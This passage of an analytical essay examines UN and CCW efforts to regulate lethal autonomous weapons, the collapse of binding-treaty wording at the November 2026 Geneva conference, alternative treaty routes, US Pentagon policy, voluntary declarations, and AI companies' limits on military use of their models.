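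Supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. On 22 December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked only for a report on states' views. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged governments to follow the resolution with treaty negotiations. The next resolution, in December 2024, created a new UN forum for discussion (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and the talks expanded to New York in 2025.

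The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It also expressed concern about "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the final vote. Two votes in the table are from the Assembly's disarmament committee, which considers each resolution before the full Assembly does.

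| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |

The vote totals vary with attendance, but the share in favour has barely changed. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the first resolution in committee, while China, Israel and six others abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The UN's account of the December 2024 session records three votes against, from Belarus, North Korea and Russia. In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

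These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution in committee, though it didn't want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, 33 fewer than voted for the October resolution. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, so a government can vote for one without changing what its army does.

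Support for starting negotiations within the CCW has grown too. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of 44 delegations. The 44 included France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have substantial arms industries, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, which is still far short of consensus.

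### What the opponents object to

The United States made the most detailed case against a new treaty in a paper it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It argued that humanitarian law already contains the necessary prohibitions and restrictions. For decades, armies have used weapons that select their own targets, including the Patriot and homing missiles that lock on after launch, and the United States maintained that this has caused no legal controversy. It also repeated its earlier argument that new bans might cause civilian deaths by slowing the development of more precise weapons.

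Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, yet no one concluded that the weapon was illegal. A long record of lawful use is therefore weak evidence that the existing rules prevent mistakes. Most of the older weapons also either defend a ship or a base against missiles or finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, so we can learn little from their record about drones that search a wide area for people.

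American officials also explain in the paper why they dislike the word "control". Their example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants, so automation can sometimes carry out a person's intentions better than the person can. However, a pilot always wants to avoid the ground, so engineers can build that wish into the software. A commander's wishes are harder to build in because they depend on who is near the target when the munition strikes.

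The United States has nevertheless proposed rules of its own, together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Their draft articles would forbid designing autonomous weapons to do any of the following:

- target civilians or spread terror among them
- carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive harm to civilians
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible

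These rules would apply to the design stage, so they could cover manufacturers as well as commanders. But "invariably" sets a very low standard, because a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would pass, although other rules would still forbid those nine attacks. The articles also list factors that affect whether a soldier may lawfully rely on the software, such as its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency. This guidance is useful to lawyers, but it leaves the decision to each army.

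In the paper's last argument, the United States prefers the CCW's expert group as the forum because the group includes all interested states and works by consensus. The United States warns that efforts elsewhere could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches".

Russia's reasons overlap with these. Its delegates argued in November 2026 that existing law governs autonomous technology, according to Jurist, a legal news service. They also cited a 2024 working paper in which Russia called for the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. Russia goes further than the United States in resisting even the start of negotiations, though it could still veto the result.

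China supports a ban on using LAWS but not on developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. China defines LAWS as indiscriminate lethal systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can stop. A drone with a working abort command would fall outside this definition. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the Chinese ban would add little to existing limits on use, and it would not restrict production.

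India has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the discussion. Israel considers existing law adequate. It was one of the large arms producers that opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

The opponents' claim that existing law suffices would be more convincing if governments agreed on what that law requires. The United States thinks people can exercise the necessary control through software and autonomous functions, while many treaty supporters want a person to monitor each attack. Opponents also have a practical reason to prefer consensus, which lets each of them take part in the CCW talks, shape the text and still block any result it dislikes.

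### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, two months after the expert group adopted its weakened report. Before the group adopted it, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted whether states would agree at all. On the first day of the conference, a dispute over observers' rights held up proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda.

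UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

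Løvold's account makes it possible to follow how the text shrank.

| Time | Main wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supports this |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Brackets mark every operative part as disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly specify and codify existing law |
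| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The text no longer promises a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentions binding elements |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappear |

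The phrase Guterres had asked for was therefore among the last to be removed. By Friday, the majority had also conceded that a protocol would add new rules only "where appropriate". It kept making concessions to win the support of Russia and the United States, but Russia still objected to the wording on the screen at 2:00.

Delegates said in the corridors that Russia was playing a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home to resist demands abroad. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. If that was true, no compromise containing the word "negotiations" could have succeeded that night. If it was a tactic, it worked, because the other delegations could not check the claim and were running out of time.

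Responsibility for the outcome is harder to divide. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, and both had worked to weaken the text. But the objections he describes from the final hours came from Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 version, since it never had to decide once Russia refused.

The final decision gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will choose between them only after the drafting. Any state that objects to a binding text can therefore wait until the end to block it.

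### Progress or failure?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The wording partly supports him. The previous mandate, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called for the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", while the new one calls for the instrument itself. The new mandate also has a deadline, and a binding protocol remains possible. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that military powers had imposed many obstacles but that "at least it remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

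Moving from elements to an instrument gained little that the United States had not already accepted. Two years earlier, in its 2024 paper, the United States had written that the old mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". The move did not persuade either opponent to accept binding rules.

Campaigners and the ICRC called the result a failure. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said it "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

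The CCW's record supports the pessimists. The Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, although its members agreed in 2003 on a protocol for clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Even if states adopt a new protocol in 2028, it will take time to enter into force. The protocol on blinding lasers, which hardly any army opposed, took from October 1995 to July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

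Drones are developing much faster than that. The Molniya apparently went from limited autonomy to choosing its own targets in two years, the length of the new mandate. The conference was a failure for anyone who wants to stop the weapons before states mass-produce them, even if it was the best result the consensus rule allowed. It was a modest success for a government that mainly wants to keep Russia and the United States in the talks.

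### Making a treaty elsewhere

Supporters have several ways around the deadlock, including one within the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties and notes that states outside the CCW could also attend. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would be enough if all of them agreed to use this procedure.

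Adopting a protocol would be harder than calling the conference, however. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that this lets it veto the protocol. Supporters might answer that the article doesn't mention consensus, but they would risk negotiating a text for a year and then losing that argument.

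The General Assembly avoids this problem because it can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. In March of that year, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a UN conference. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly a few days later, and it passed with only those three countries against. China and Russia abstained. China joined in 2020, which shows that a treaty can attract a major power that did not vote for it, but Russia has never joined.

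Willing states could also hold their own conference, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would then set their own rules of procedure and could admit only states that accept the basic aim. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that regional forums in Latin America and Africa have already issued joint calls for regulation, and these forums could provide the first members. The following comparison shows the probable gains and losses of each route.

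| Route | Who could block it | Likely content | Would the main military powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CCW mandate | Any party | Close to existing law | Possibly, if it asks little of them |
| Conference under Article 8 | Perhaps any party, at adoption | Somewhat stronger | Uncertain |
| General Assembly | Only a large group of states | Could ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Probably few at first |
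| Separate conference | Only participants, under their own rules | Could be the strongest | Probably very few at first |

A treaty without the main military powers would leave the biggest drone producers free to continue. It would also miss important suppliers of parts. If the United States stayed out, the treaty could not oblige it to control the American components that end up in Russian drones. Members would gain no assurance about their most dangerous rivals, which matters most to countries near Russia. European members of NATO would also need rules for fighting beside American units that used the banned weapons. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in joint operations with states that never joined.

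Still, states should compare such a treaty with what the CCW can realistically produce. If a CCW protocol bound every major power but only repeated existing law, Russian and French factories could make the same drones as before. A separate treaty with a real ban would not stop the Russian factories, but it would stop the French ones if France joined. It could also prohibit transfers through members' territory and restore the clause on production and transfers that the expert group dropped in September.

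The American warning about fragmentation is partly right, because two treaties with different definitions would make joint operations and exports harder to manage. But the CCW's members already interpret the law differently, so a second treaty would disrupt little existing agreement. The more practical risk is that a separate process would take effort away from Geneva and let opponents leave the CCW talks without being blamed. Supporters could reduce that risk by beginning outside talks during the two-year mandate and working from the expert group's definition. If the group produced a binding protocol in 2028, supporters could merge their work into it.

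Stop Killer Robots thinks that the choice of route matters less than starting, which is reasonable as a campaign strategy. But a treaty meant to limit proliferation needs producers to join more than it needs many members, so its sponsors should find out which drone-making countries would accept each route before choosing one.

### What American policy allows

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, contains the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons that any major power has published. It is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, particularly "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its commanders did not mean to attack.

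The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve most new ones before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement and whether testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions. Some types are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and guns like the Phalanx that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision. A drone that hunts people would normally need approval, which the officials could grant. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

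The directive adds little protection against proliferation because it leaves sales abroad to the government's ordinary procedures for exporting sensitive technology. A government can also change its own rules without other countries' agreement, as the Pentagon may already have done with its January 2026 memo on AI. A treaty would make such changes slower and more visible.

The Trump administration's priority is to field more autonomous weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the administration's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in them. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer.

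Vincent (2026) describes the timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team issued its memo on 30 November and has until the end of December to discuss the new command's powers with Congress. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation by law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act in time.

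The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Despite the command's name, many of these weapons may still have pilots or need a person's approval to attack, so its creation would not prove that the United States has decided to let machines choose human targets. But a large fleet of capable drones is most of what an army would need to do so. If the timetable holds, the command will be running more than a year before the CCW's mandate ends, and American negotiators would then be discussing limits on weapons that the command exists to build.

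### Voluntary declarations

The United States has also promoted non-binding international standards. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which lists ten measures for all military uses of AI. They include reviewing weapons for legality, training personnel, testing systems and making it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the CCW talks because it covers decision-support systems such as Maven as well as weapons. Unlike a treaty, it has no penalty for governments that ignore it, and none of the ten measures restricts exports.

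The Netherlands began a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Just Security lists meetings in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026, and reports that Kenya will host the next one in Nairobi in April 2027. The Dutch government wanted to widen the discussion beyond LAWS and to involve companies and researchers as well as diplomats. The organisers left Russia out of the summits because of its invasion of Ukraine.

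In September 2025, an expert commission advising REAIM recommended that people remain responsible for military AI from its design to its use, and that no AI program ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The summits have since lost influence. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the United States and China both declined to sign the declaration in 2026, and suggests that their absence made other countries hesitate too.

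The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two rivals both build the weapons although both would be better off if neither did. A declaration doesn't solve this, because it carries no penalty for a state that builds the weapons and gives its rival no assurance. It can help when governments want the same thing for their own reasons. No army wants its drones to attack its own troops, for example, so a shared standard for testing may spread without enforcement.

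The United States prefers voluntary standards to treaties, but it has also opposed some non-binding texts. In November 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI, including one on its use in the command of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Both resolutions passed in committee.

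### Limits set by AI companies

Companies can refuse to let an army use their products in autonomous weapons. The best-known case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic was willing to supply its Claude models for most military work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons. He did not reject them on principle, and wrote that they might one day prove important for national defence.

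The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier had to allow all lawful uses. The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do next than about who should decide. Hegseth responded to the refusal by ordering that Anthropic be labelled a supply-chain risk, which can lose the company other customers who work for the military.

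The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and an army can't easily make plans that rely on a supplier that might withdraw a product during a war. Anthropic's position is strongest on the technical question of reliability, because a manufacturer may know better than its customer how often its product fails. Refusing to sell a product for a use its maker considers unsafe is also different from deciding national policy, as long as the customer can buy from somebody else.

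That last condition is also why such refusals restrain so little. OpenAI soon accepted the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's limit also does not cover decision support, and American forces used Claude to help plan the strikes on Iran in the same period. Small drones can run on freely available image-recognition models, which require no contract.
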